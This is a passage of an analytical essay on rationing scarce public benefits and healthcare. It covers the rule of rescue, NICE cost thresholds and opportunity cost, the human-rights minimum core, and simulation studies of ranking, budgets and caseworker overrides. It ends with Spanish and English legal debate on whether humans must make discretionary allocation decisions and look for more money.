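When people hear about a particular patient, they often feel that somebody must find the money, wherever the patient ranks. Jonsen called this the rule of rescue in *Bentham in a box* (1986). *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* quotes his description: "Our moral response to the imminence of death demands that we rescue the doomed." Jonsen thought the impulse had great moral significance but could grow into a compulsion.

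In *The rule of rescue* (2003), McKie and Richardson offer a utilitarian defence, arguing that rescues reassure everyone that their community values life. Justice Albie Sachs made a related point in Soobramoney's case, writing that the right to emergency treatment reassures the whole population and reflects people's shock when a hospital turns away somebody who is "battered and bleeding".

The obvious objection is that being known to the public does not give a person a better claim. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* quotes McKie and Richardson themselves asking why people lucky or manipulative enough to attract media attention should have a special claim on resources. Local television helped Coby Howard's neighbours in Oregon raise money for him, and a child with the same illness but a less active community would have received less.

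A public campaign can still serve a fair purpose if it draws attention to a whole group, as the outrage over Seattle's dialysis committee did, but giving money only to the patient who appears on television is harder to defend.

### The patients nobody sees

When a health service moves money to an identified patient, it has less to spend on other, unidentified patients. Economists call the loss to those patients the opportunity cost, and England has unusually good figures for estimating it.

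NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which medicines are worth their price, now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (here called a healthy year). The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026. The threshold is the most that NICE will normally recommend paying, not an estimate of what a healthy year costs elsewhere in the NHS, which seems to be much less. According to *Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, the UK health department has used a figure of £15,000 for each healthy year that other NHS spending produces.

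Take a medicine that costs £300,000 and gives one woman ten healthy years. That is £30,000 a year, in the middle of NICE's range. If the NHS pays for it by cutting other care, the effect on everyone's health is:

net gain = 10 − (300,000 ÷ 15,000) = 10 − 20 = −10 healthy years

The result depends heavily on the £15,000 figure. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists several estimates from £5,000 to £18,317, all from the same core group of researchers.

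| Cost of a healthy year in the care that is cut | Healthy years other patients lose | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | 60 | −50 |
| £15,000 | 20 | −10 |
| £18,317 | 16.4 | −6.4 |
| £30,000 | 10 | 0 |

These estimates use data from 2013 or earlier, and costs have risen since. The correct figure today may be higher, but it would have to reach £30,000 for the woman's treatment to do no net harm. For very rare diseases, NICE can accept between £100,000 and £300,000 per healthy year. At the top of that range, each healthy year gained could deprive other patients of 20.

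NICE expects the higher standard threshold to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. A critic quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* thinks NHS patients will lose more than they gain. An earlier study reached a similar conclusion about new medicines. *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, from the drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, responds that the study depends on the £15,000 estimate. The industry has an interest in higher prices, but it is right that much depends on that estimate.

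Taurek's argument also applies here. The 20 lost years could mean that two people each die ten years early, or that 7,300 people each lose one day. In the second case, nobody loses nearly as much as the woman would without her medicine, so somebody who refuses to add up small losses would treat her. Both cases count as 20 years in the calculation, and the NHS seldom knows which one it faces.

Opportunity cost is a stronger argument against reallocating existing money than against appropriating more. If Parliament votes new money for the medicine, no existing patient loses treatment, and taxpayers bear the cost instead. But Parliament could spend the new £300,000 on care that produces 20 healthy years, which was Kitzhaber's argument in Oregon. A campaign for one patient is therefore more convincing if it explains why that patient should benefit first from any extra money.

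### What human rights law requires

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, covers rights to social security, food, housing and health. Each state that joins must take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" to achieve these rights progressively. Australia, Brazil and Spain have joined. South Africa joined in 2015, after Soobramoney's case, and the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

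The South African constitution refers to "available resources" without the word "maximum". In 1997 the Constitutional Court largely accepted the province's budget as the limit. Under the treaty, whether the state could have raised or moved more money also matters. The UN committee that monitors the treaty counts international aid among a state's resources, and expects a state that deliberately cuts back on a right to justify this in light of everything it could have used. The committee does not set tax levels or tell a government how to divide its budget, which makes the duty harder to enforce.

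Scott and Alston, in *Adjudicating Constitutional Priorities in a Transnational Context*, warned that the reasoning in *Soobramoney* would be problematic if courts repeated it. The Constitutional Court later became more demanding, notably in *Blue Moonlight*, where it refused to accept a city's own failure to budget as an excuse.

The committee added a minimum core in its General Comment No. 3 of 1990. If a significant number of people in a country lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or basic education, the committee presumes the state is in breach. The state can answer by showing it has made every effort to use all its resources to meet these needs first. In 2008 the committee applied the idea to social security, where the core is a benefit large enough for essentials such as food, basic housing and health care.

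The minimum core is important for cash benefits such as South Africa's distress grant, which is too small to pay for enough food, but it would probably not have helped Soobramoney, because long-term dialysis is expensive specialist care. A government that put the minimum core first might even have moved money from dialysis to clinics and vaccines.

In *Grootboom*, a housing case from 2000, the Constitutional Court declined to define a minimum core, saying that people's needs vary too much and that it lacked the information. Two years later, in a case about a drug that reduces the transmission of HIV from mother to child, it added that the state could not possibly give everyone even a core service immediately. The court still ordered the government to make the drug more widely available. The manufacturer had offered it free for five years, so cost was a much weaker excuse than it had been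 for dialysis.

The legal scholar David Bilchitz replies that a minimum core can be a strong priority without being an absolute duty. Without a minimum core, a government can have a reasonable long-term plan and still leave people hungry in the meantime. Treating the core as a priority answers the objection that it is unaffordable, but a government may then treat the minimum as all it has to provide. The principle also gives no way to choose between people if 1,000 are below the minimum and there is money for 800.

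### A fair procedure

Since people disagree about who should come first, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed judging the procedure as well as the result. They developed four conditions in the 1990s, originally for American health insurers:

1. Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are public.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
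3. Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the rules can change in response to new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the first three conditions are met.

Persad and colleagues agree that the public must be able to understand, discuss and revise an allocation system. But they object, as do Kerstein and Bognar, that a fair procedure can still produce an unjust result. A committee could publish its reasons, hear appeals and still give too little weight to disabled people's lives. Daniels and Sabin can reply that people who disagree about justice still need a decision they can accept. The two points are compatible, since the relevance condition already excludes some unjust reasons.

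A published algorithm can meet part of the first condition. Anybody can read Missouri's rule that an applicant needs 18 points, but the rule does not include the reason the threshold is 18 and not 15. The state has to give that reason separately, and if the reason is the budget, it should say so. The published material must also be detailed enough for outsiders to reproduce a result, and the Ombudsman doubted that Australia's was.

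Publishing an algorithm makes it easier to check whether its criteria are relevant. Readers can see whether a formula counts churchgoing, as Seattle's committee did, or leaves out a neighbour's help. But only people can decide whether the weights are acceptable, and the weights may be too complicated for most people to judge.

Software can register an appeal and recalculate a score, but the third condition requires someone with the power to accept new evidence, replace a wrong result and change the rule. South Africa's tribunal for the distress grant and Australia's home care assessors each lack part of this power.

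Enforcement needs a court, an auditor or a regulator. Software can help them by recording every decision and letting them rerun it with different data. Addington's doctors could explain their choices to a judge, but without such software the judge would have found it much harder to check their decisions about hundreds of other patients.

The four conditions apply to the budget as well as to the ranking. Publishing the order in which Bolsa Família admits families does little for a family near the end of the queue if the government does not also explain how it set the number of places for the month.

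## Simulation studies: better ranking, more places or a few human overrides

A real programme has one budget and one way of ranking people at a time, so it is hard to tell from cases like Brazil's or Australia's how much a better ranking or a larger budget would each have helped. Since 2023, several researchers have varied the two separately, either in a mathematical model or by applying hypothetical cut-offs to real records. One group has also worked out how an official should use a limited number of overrides.

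### More places or a better score

Suppose an agency has some money to spare. It can pay for more places, or it can improve the score that decides who gets the existing ones, for instance by collecting more data about applicants. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these options with what he calls the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = gain from slightly more places ÷ gain from a slightly better score

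If the ratio is above 1, a small increase in places does more good than an equally small improvement in the score. In his simplest model, the benefit people would get from help follows a bell curve, and the programme helps those with the highest predicted benefit. When places are scarce, the ratio is then roughly:

ratio ≈ γ ÷ α

α is the share of the population that the programme can help, and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. For a programme with places for 2 percent of the population and a score with a correlation of 0.2, which explains 4 percent of the variation in benefit, the ratio γ/α is 0.2 ÷ 0.02 = 10. This is an approximation, and the true figure could be as low as a quarter of this, or higher if the average benefit is large.

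A better score only improves the choice of the 2 percent who get a place, whereas each new place goes to somebody who would otherwise get nothing. Raising the value of each place has the same weakness as a better score, because it helps only people who already have a place. Brazil faced a choice between larger payments and more places in 2026, when the government found room in the budget to increase Bolsa Família payments while families were still waiting to join.

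Perdomo limits his results to help that mostly does good, such as cash, vaccines or tutoring, so they do not cover an invasive medical test that could harm the wrong patient. He also assumes that the agency knows what extra places and better data would cost.

An agency may care more about reaching the people in greatest need than about the total benefit. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) adapts the ratio to this aim by measuring the share of the worst-off that a programme reaches. The table applies the paper's formula to 1,000 applicants, including the 200 worst-off, with a score that explains 20 percent of the variation in need.

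| Places now | Worst-off people reached by 10 more places | Worst-off people reached by a score that explains 21% instead of 20% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3 | 0.24 | 22 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Adding places helps more than improving the score in every row, but the advantage is much smaller when the programme is already large. The better choice also depends on cost. If each place costs $1,000, ten more cost $10,000. In the middle row, the better score is then the better buy only if it costs less than $10,000 ÷ 2.5 = $4,000, or $4 per applicant.

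That can favour either option. An extra home visit would cost far more than $4 per applicant. But correcting the software costs about the same for 1,000 applicants as for ten million, and with ten million the improvement would be worth up to $40 million. A large national programme may therefore have good reason to improve its scoring first. Perdomo replies in effect that agencies usually have plenty of records already and can predict better only by learning more about each person, which gets more expensive as the number of applicants grows.

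A better score also does more than extra places in two situations, even before considering costs. One is when the agency has places for a reasonable share of people but chooses almost at random, so any useful information helps a lot. The other is when the score is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need, so the few remaining mistakes are the only reason anyone misses out. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore call prediction a "first and last-mile effort."

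### The German unemployment records

The same study tested the theory on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. The researchers trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and used it to predict how long people who lost their jobs in 2015 would be out of work. It explained 15 percent of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15 percent of the periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

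Of every 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 will be out of work for more than a year. If the employment office had 100 places and used the model to fill them, about 42 of those 150 people would get one, compared with 15 in a random draw. With 250 places, about 84 would. To reach three-quarters of the group, the office would need roughly 400 places, well over twice the size of the group.

A perfect model would find 100 people with the original 100 places, more than the real model finds with 250. Accuracy therefore matters, but the study shows that the small improvements an agency can realistically make are usually worth less than a similar increase in places.

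The researchers also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree with at most four questions in a row, which fits on a sheet of paper. It reached 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people at risk than the complex model. An agency could make up this difference with some extra places, and its caseworkers would be able to explain the rule, whereas Arkansas was unable to explain its home care algorithm for more than a year. But finding people at risk is only useful if the support works, and the study did not measure whether it shortened anyone's unemployment.

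Results like these depend on the programme. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole groups, such as neighbourhoods, only when inequality is low and the budget is high. Yet in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) describe a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individual households worked much better than choosing neighbourhoods. They conclude that no general theory can determine what every agency should improve.

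One method uses an agency's own data to work out how to divide its budget, and has been applied to German employment services and cash payments in Ethiopia. The agency calculates how much good the programme would do with different numbers of places, payment amounts and kinds of data. If an extra dollar does more good in one use than in another, the agency should move money there until the difference disappears. This is the most realistic of the approaches in this section, because it treats the number of places as a choice. But it starts from a fixed total budget and assumes that the agency can move money freely between software and benefits, which the law may not allow.

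### Gaps between groups when places are scarce

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines how two common rules divide places between groups as the budget shrinks. A count of the people a programme reaches does not show which groups they belong to.

Under hierarchical prioritisation, the agency puts people into categories and serves the top category completely before it moves to the next. If the money runs out partway through a category, everybody in it has the same chance of getting a place. Bolsa Família's order of admission is a detailed version of this. Under weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the places, so no category is left with nothing.

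In a hypothetical city, 1,000 people need housing, half in the north and half in the south. The agency classes 200 people as urgent, 150 from the north and 50 from the south, and the other 800 as less urgent. Under the weighted rule, 40 percent of places go to the urgent category and 60 percent to the less urgent one. The table gives the share of people in each half of the city who get a place.

| Places | Hierarchical: north / south | Ratio | Weighted: north / south | Ratio |
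|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% / 100% | 1.0 | 82.5% / 77.5% | 1.1 |
| 600 | 65% / 55% | 1.2 | 61.5% / 50.5% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 30% / 10% | 3.0 | 22.5% / 17.5% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 15% / 5% | 3.0 | 11.3% / 8.8% | 1.3 |

Neither rule takes account of where people live. With 600 places, northerners are only slightly more likely to get one under the hierarchical rule. With 200 places they are three times as likely, because all the places go to the urgent category and most urgent cases are in the north.

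How fair the programme appears also depends on the measure. When the number of places falls from 200 to 100 under the hierarchical rule, northerners remain three times as likely as southerners to get a place, but the gap between the two groups narrows from 20 percentage points to 10. Moon and Guha recommend looking at the ratio as well as the gap, and use its logarithm so that "twice as likely" and "half as likely" count as equally large differences. They think the ratio is closer to what applicants experience, which is plausible, but they did not ask any applicants.

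They also warn that the ratio can become arbitrarily large, but this happens only if one group is almost absent from the top category. In the example, the ratio never exceeds 3, however few places there are. If 195 of the urgent cases were in the north and five in the south, it would be 39.

The weighted rule keeps the ratio down, but with 100 places it houses only 40 urgent cases, while the hierarchical rule houses 100. With 1,000 places, the weighted rule leaves 200 empty because it reserves more places for urgent cases than there are urgent cases. Moon and Guha assume for simplicity that nobody reassigns these places, though most real agencies would.

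They illustrate the effect with figures on people in Toronto's shelters. If the city housed 5 percent of them and put families before single adults, 5.5 percent of refugees would get housing, compared with 4.4 percent of other people, because refugees are more often in families. The gap is only about one percentage point, but refugees would be 26 percent more likely to get housing. Giving 70 percent of places to families and 30 percent to single adults would reduce this to 13 percent. The population figures are real, but the researchers invented the rules and chose the weights arbitrarily, so the example shows what could happen in Toronto, not how the city allocates housing.

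It also does not establish whether the difference is unfair. Refugees should get more housing in this situation if families with children need it more urgently, but single adults have good reason to complain if the city puts families first out of habit.

### Why a more accurate score can widen the gap

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026) argue in *The Accuracy Trap* that a more accurate score widens these differences when places are very scarce. Suppose that one group's average need is higher than another's. An inaccurate score contains a lot of random error, which lifts some people from the second group above the cut-off. As that error shrinks, more of the places go to the group with the higher average need.

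For very high cut-offs, they derive this relationship:

D ∝ e^(t × ρ × Δ)

- D is how many times more likely a member of the higher-need group is to get a place.
- t is the cut-off score, which rises as places become scarcer.
- ρ (rho) is the accuracy of the score, from 0 for pure chance to 1 for a perfect measure of need.
- Δ (delta) is the difference between the groups' average need.

In the formula, the ratio grows exponentially with the product of scarcity, accuracy and the difference between the groups, so it does not grow if any of the three is zero.

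The following table uses the group averages from their simulation of 20,000 people. These averages are half a standard deviation apart. An accuracy of 0.4 means the score explains about 16 percent of the variation in need within each group, close to the 15 percent the German model explains for unemployment.

| Share of people who get a place | Accuracy 0.4: higher-need / lower-need group | Ratio | Accuracy 1: higher-need / lower-need group | Ratio |
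|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% / 46% | 1.2 | 60% / 40% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 6.0% / 4.0% | 1.5 | 7.4% / 2.6% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 1.3% / 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.6% / 0.4% | 3.9 |

Perfect accuracy raises the ratio from 1.2 to 1.5 when there are places for half the people, and from 1.5 to 2.9 when there are places for 5 percent. As places become scarcer, the ratio grows less sharply than "exponential" suggests, because the cut-off rises slowly. Under a perfect score, cutting the places from 5 percent to 1 percent increases the ratio by only about a third.

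The researchers then tested the idea on two sets of real records. The first came from a child welfare agency in Toronto and covered 583 families. A language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether each recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score rose with the share of its notes that showed no progress. The second set came from a US cancer registry and covered about 135,000 breast cancer patients. A statistical model predicted which of them would die of the disease within five years.

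| Records and groups | Selected when 75% get a place | Ratio | Selected when 5% get a place | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: inner / outer Toronto | 78% / 74% | 1.1 | 9.1% / 3.2% | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer: Black / White patients | 83% / 74% | 1.1 | 8.8% / 4.5% | 2.0 |

The ratio rises with scarcity in both cases, as the theory predicts. The Toronto result is fragile because it is based on far fewer people than the cancer result. Five percent of 583 families is only 29, about 16 from inner Toronto and 13 from the outer city.

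But the cancer records also show why a wider gap may not be a problem. White patients are the "disadvantaged" group here because the ranking selects them less often. In the same records, 10.7 percent of Black patients and 5.5 percent of White patients died of breast cancer within five years, so a score that selects Black patients twice as often reflects a real difference in risk. Adding chance to the score would make selection rates more equal by moving help away from patients who are more likely to die. Moon and colleagues accept that their formula does not show whether a gap is good or bad.

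The case against accuracy is stronger when the score measures something other than need. The Toronto score depends partly on what caseworkers write down. If caseworkers in inner Toronto recorded progress less carefully, a precise ranking based on their notes would create a large difference between families. What selection involves also matters, since a visit from a child welfare agency may bring a family help or unwelcome scrutiny.

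In both tests, the researchers applied hypothetical cut-offs instead of following an actual allocation, and they varied accuracy by adding random noise to their own scores. The results show that less accurate scores narrow the gap. They are weaker evidence that more accurate scores would widen it, because new information might also correct a mistaken difference between the groups.

Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies calculate the ratio for several possible budgets before they adopt a score. If the ratio rises steeply, an agency could put everyone above a certain score into one band and draw lots among them. A lottery makes sense when the score cannot reliably distinguish between people near the top, but it wastes information when the score can. More places would reduce the ratio without wasting that information.

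### When to use one of a few overrides

Caseworkers can also change who gets a place, and unlike random noise, they may know something the score leaves out. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model an official who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, two households apply for one place, and the standing rule gives it to the one that is worse off. The official can use an override to give it to the other household if that one would benefit more.

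An override used today is not available tomorrow. The official should therefore use one only if:

gain from overriding now ≥ expected future gain lost by having one override fewer

Suppose that each month there is a 50 percent chance that the rule already makes the best choice, a 25 percent chance that an override would gain 2 points of welfare, and a 25 percent chance that it would gain 10. The official has one override and two months left. Saving it for the last month is worth, on average:

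(0.5 × 0) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 10) = 3

The official should therefore override now for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. In the last month, there is nothing left to save for, and any gain is worth taking. With three months left, saving the override is worth more, because there are two later chances of a gain of 10:

(0.25 × 10) + (0.75 × 3) = 4.75

An official with two overrides and three months left can be less strict. Saving the second override is worth only 1.25, so a gain of 2 is enough to justify using one now.

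The same calculation helps to decide how many overrides to allow. Over three months, the official can expect these gains:

| Overrides allowed | Expected total gain | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.6 |

The first override achieves about two-thirds of the gain from unlimited overrides. If checking each override counts as a loss of one point, the agency should allow two. But the model assumes that the official always judges the gain correctly and wants the best result, so an extra override can never do harm. A government that worries about favouritism or poor judgment will want fewer overrides than the model suggests, or will want somebody to review them.

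### Routine corrections and rare emergencies

The main theorem in Pokharel and colleagues concerns how often a good official overrides. This depends on whether the gains are similar to one another or include a few very large ones. If all the gains double, the value of waiting doubles too, so the official overrides exactly as often as before.

In two hypothetical programmes, half of all decisions would benefit from an override, and the average gain in those cases is 6. In the first, every such gain is 6. In the second, 19 out of 20 are 1 and the other is 101. With one override and two months left, saving the override for next month is worth 3 on average in both programmes, so the official should use it this month only if the gain is more than 3. That happens in half of all cases in the first programme and in one in 40 in the second.

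A low number of overrides may therefore mean that officials are sensibly waiting for an emergency, that the score is good, or that staff are afraid to disagree with it. The agency cannot tell which from the number alone.

The model also implies that the length of the quota period matters. If overrides expire monthly, officials have a reason to use them on trivial cases in the last few days, and if the new quota is small, they have none to spare for an emergency early the next month. A yearly quota gives them more freedom to wait, though the same thing can happen in the last weeks of the year. For rare emergencies, a separate route outside the quota seems safer, similar to Australia's pathway for people with motor neurone disease. Pokharel and colleagues add that software should help officials judge when to use an override, as well as point out which cases might need one.

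### What caseworkers did in St. Louis

The researchers compared the model with real decisions using records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no algorithm to override at the time, so the researchers used a decision tree to work out the usual pattern of placements and counted each departure from it as an override.

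Caseworkers responded to the number of free places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds of a caseworker moving someone down from transitional housing to a shelter were 19 percent lower. The odds of moving someone up were 10 percent higher, but that result is statistically weak. The odds of a caseworker departing from the pattern were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

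This fits the idea that officials ration their exceptions, but simpler explanations fit too. Anybody would offer transitional housing more readily when there is room. The Monday effect may be due to households that waited over the weekend and arrived in a worse state. The researchers also could not tell from the records whether the exceptions were good decisions, because they could not observe how much each household would have gained from either option. They describe their comparison as an initial check of the model, and it is too indirect to justify any particular quota.

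### Where the extra money would come from

Most of these models use a fixed budget. Those that compare a better score with more places let the number of places rise, but they assume that the agency has the money and only has to decide how to spend it. None includes a finance ministry that refuses a request for more funding, a contingency fund with legal conditions or a legislature that votes too late.

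The simulation studies also assume that how a programme chooses people doesn't affect its future budget, but it did for South Africa's distress grant and for kidney dialysis in the United States. A model that leaves out this effect may overestimate or underestimate the value of a better score.

The official in the override model can change which of two households gets the only place, but cannot report that both need one or ask for a second. None of these studies has data on whether such requests succeed. To find out, researchers would need to record when officials reported a shortfall, whom they told, and whether any money followed.

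## The proposal to reserve such decisions for humans: Spain's debate and the duty to look for money

A real official can ask for more money, unlike the one in the override model. Legal scholars in Spain have been debating which public decisions a computer should never take alone. Most of the debate is about discretion in general, but it matters for benefits because deciding to ask for more money usually involves discretion.

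### The reserve of humanity

Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law in Barcelona, argues that the law should reserve some decisions for people. He calls this a "reserve of humanity" and compares it to the Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers. In *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024), he applies the idea to every decision that involves discretion, which software may support but a person must make. He accepts full automation where the law leaves no room for judgment, unless the applicant has a right to be heard before the decision.

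He starts from the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He reads this right as requiring officials with discretion to gather the necessary information, give each relevant fact its proper weight and explain the result, rather than simply pick any lawful option they like.

Fixed rules conflict with this duty because the programmer decides cases before anyone knows their details. English lawyers call this fettering discretion. An authority may have a policy, but it must listen to an applicant who argues for an exception. Spain's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2015. A statute had given the government discretion over certain medicine prices, but the government issued a regulation that reduced the decision to a calculation based on a single parameter. The court annulled that part of the regulation.

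This is a good argument against rigid rules, but it applies equally to a clerk with a rigid manual. The human assessors in Australia, for example, also had their discretion fettered, because they could not change a home care level.

Ponce Solé argues that systems that learn from data lack empathy. A person's poverty, disability or honest mistake can be relevant to a decision, and he thinks only someone who can understand that person's situation can weigh it properly. A machine can imitate this understanding, but it does not suffer, grow old or die. He adds that machines cannot make abductive inferences, which are guesses at the best explanation for incomplete facts. If a man on a disability benefit misses two appointments and stops answering letters, a fixed rule would end his benefit, but an official might guess that he is in hospital and phone his sister.

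Ponce Solé limited his conclusions to the technology of 2023, and his claim about inference no longer holds for current language models. They can easily generate the explanation that the man might be in hospital, and may generate others that a busy official would miss. The claim still holds for the fixed rules used to ration most benefits. The argument about empathy is harder to test, because empathy may also lead officials to favour people who resemble them. Ponce Solé replies that empathy differs from sympathy, and that seeing a case from several points of view makes an official more impartial.

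He also cites the argument that if a computer exercises discretion, officials will be tempted to avoid responsibility for its decisions. This argument does not depend on what machines can do. It seems the strongest reason to have a person decide what happens when a budget runs out, since somebody has chosen the size of that budget.

### The argument from dignity

In *El humanismo del derecho administrativo de nuestro tiempo*, Vaquer Caballería (2023) bases his case on human dignity, which the Spanish constitution makes a foundation of the political order. Spain's Constitutional Court has held that the state must treat a person as a member of the legal community and not merely as an object of public power. He connects this with Kant's principle that we should never treat people only as means. He describes automated administration as "literally inhuman". He also thinks that carers, teachers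 and others who provide personal services need to form relationships of trust.

He expects automation to make large volumes of rule-bound work more efficient, but worries that administrators will adapt their aims to their tools. For example, a Spanish equality law of 2022 asks public bodies to make their algorithms transparent and less biased whenever this is technically feasible. He objects to that condition, arguing that a public body should give up the algorithm if the safeguards are not feasible.

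The argument from dignity, unlike the argument about inference, will not weaken as AI improves. But an official who signs a form letter can also treat a person as an object, and a long wait for a human decision can leave someone without food. Dignity is therefore a better reason for giving people access to an official when something goes wrong than for making officials handle every application.

### Scholars who accept more automation

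Ponce Solé quotes two Spanish colleagues who disagree with him. Gamero has no objection in principle to automating discretionary decisions, except where a law forbids it. Discretion exists so that an authority can adapt to the circumstances, and he thinks a well-designed algorithm may sometimes be the best way to do that. Huergo also thinks statistical AI can be used where officials have discretion or the law uses vague terms. According to Tahirí Moreno (2023), in *El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables*, Cerrillo takes a position in between and would allow automation where there is little discretion, or where the criteria are technical rather than political.

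Italy's highest administrative court has approved algorithms for a narrower group of cases. In *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (2025), Ponce Solé quotes a 2020 ruling that accepts them for large numbers of standard applications that rely on verifiable data and involve no discretion. Many benefit checks fit that description.

Tahirí Moreno thinks the Spanish debate pays too much attention to risks. For procedures that involve no discretion, he proposes treating favourable and unfavourable decisions differently. If the software finds that an applicant qualifies, the authority should pay without further checks. If it finds that the applicant does not, the authority should presume the result may be wrong, treat it as a provisional step and explain the reasons in ordinary language. The proposal concentrates human attention on the people who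 stand to lose something.

The proposal works less well when the budget is fixed, because approving one person's claim can cause another's to be refused. If 1,250 people are eligible and the software pays the first 1,000, an official who reviews the other 250 will find that they all qualify and that there is no money left. The review could help them only if somebody looked at the budget before the software spent it.

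### When the program finds no money

Many programs that check a budget refuse a payment if it is larger than the balance. The refusal involves no discretion, so Ponce Solé's reserve for humans would not clearly apply to it. But leaving the balance unchanged does involve discretion if somebody has the power to change it. The duty of care that Ponce Solé invokes can therefore support a further duty to find out whether more money is available before turning an eligible person away.

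The Complutense University of Madrid (UCM) has a step like this in its procedures. UCM's *Ejecucion presupuesto de gastos de acción social* (2015) covers some purchases by the social aid office, which supports university staff, and the office's payments to people who have left active service by the time the aid is due. A technician checks in the accounting system whether the relevant budget line has enough credit. If it does not, the procedure calls for a budget modification and lists the university's budget planning unit as a participant in this step. The step takes five to ten minutes. The technician then reserves the money, and a vice-rector later signs the payment document.

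This is a modest example. The procedure covers about 30 former staff, and a committee approves the amounts of aid, so the modification may only move money that the university already meant to spend. The document does not explain what happens if there is no money to move. But it shows that a request for more money can be a routine step that does not depend on an official's courage or sympathy. The procedure also separates the job of the accounting system, which shows the balance, from that of the technician, who acts on it.

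Ponce Solé has a formula for how much care an administration should take in supervising AI, adapted from one by the American judge Learned Hand:

c = p × D

Here c is the minimum cost of the care that the administration must take, p is the probability of harm and D is how severe the harm would be. Suppose that refusing a rent grant carries a 10 percent risk of an eviction that would do €8,000 of damage. The expected harm is 0.1 × €8,000 = €800. If asking for more money costs €30 in staff time, the official should ask.

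Taken literally, the formula would require €800 of effort even where €30 is enough. Hand's original test is more sensible, because it requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If one request in five succeeds, asking prevents €160 of expected harm, well above €30. This justifies making the request but not necessarily granting it, since the budget holder must also consider who would lose the money.

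### When the law requires a public body to find the money

The wording of a public body's statutory duty largely determines whether the body must find more money or may provide less. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reached opposite results in two cases about English councils decided 14 months apart.

In *R v Gloucestershire County Council, ex parte Barry* (1997), the council had stopped helping a 79-year-old man who lived alone with his cleaning and laundry after central government reduced its funding. A 1970 statute required councils to arrange such help if they were satisfied it was necessary to meet a disabled person's needs. The judges held, by three votes to two, that a council could consider its resources when it assessed those needs. Lord Nicholls reasoned that nobody can sensibly judge how much help a person needs without some regard to the cost. Lord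 Lloyd disagreed, pointing out that a child who needs new shoes needs them just as much if the parents cannot afford them.

Under the ruling, a council still had to provide help once it had accepted that the help was necessary, even if it was short of money. A lower court had also held that the council had to reassess people before withdrawing help they were already getting.

In *R v East Sussex County Council, ex parte Tandy* (1998), the council had cut home tuition for a girl too ill to attend school from five hours a week to three to save money. The statute required it to provide "suitable education", defined by the child's age, ability, aptitude and special needs. None of these depends on a council's finances, so the judges unanimously held that the council could not consider its resources when deciding what was suitable, though it could choose the cheaper of two suitable options. Lord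 Browne-Wilkinson noted that the council had the money but preferred to spend it on other things. Letting it avoid its duty for that reason, he wrote, would "downgrade a statutory duty to a discretionary power".

Suppose 200 people each need five hours of a service a week at £20 an hour. The full cost is £20,000 a week, but the council has budgeted only £12,000. Under the approach in *Barry*, the council may be able to reassess everybody, conclude that three hours are enough and report no shortfall. Under *Tandy*, the need stays at five hours and the council must move £8,000 a week from other spending.

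*Tandy* is the best legal support for a duty to look for money, but that support is limited. The duty fell on the council, which controlled its whole budget, and not on the official who arranged the tuition. The ruling provided no new money, so another service had to bear the cost. Parliament can avoid this result by making a statutory duty depend on resources, as it does when it creates a cash-limited benefit. For such a benefit, a duty of care might oblige an official to ask for more money and explain the answer, but it could not guarantee that the request would be granted.

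People made the cuts in both cases. Officials in East Sussex could see what the girl needed and had colleagues who could move money, but the council did not do so until a court made it. This is evidence against relying on human decision-makers alone.

### Weaknesses of relying on officials

Caseworkers rarely control a budget, so Ponce Solé's proposal would do little for an unpaid applicant if it only required a caseworker to sign the refusal. The Madrid technician can do more because the procedure connects the person who notices the shortage with the office that handles budget changes. A benefits agency would need the same connection, and the budget office would have to reply.

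People also tend to trust computer output. Ponce Solé acknowledges this automation bias and mentions drivers who died in the desert after following their satellite navigation. A "no funds" message is especially easy to accept because it may well be true. Even if it is, the official needs to ask whether anyone can find more money.

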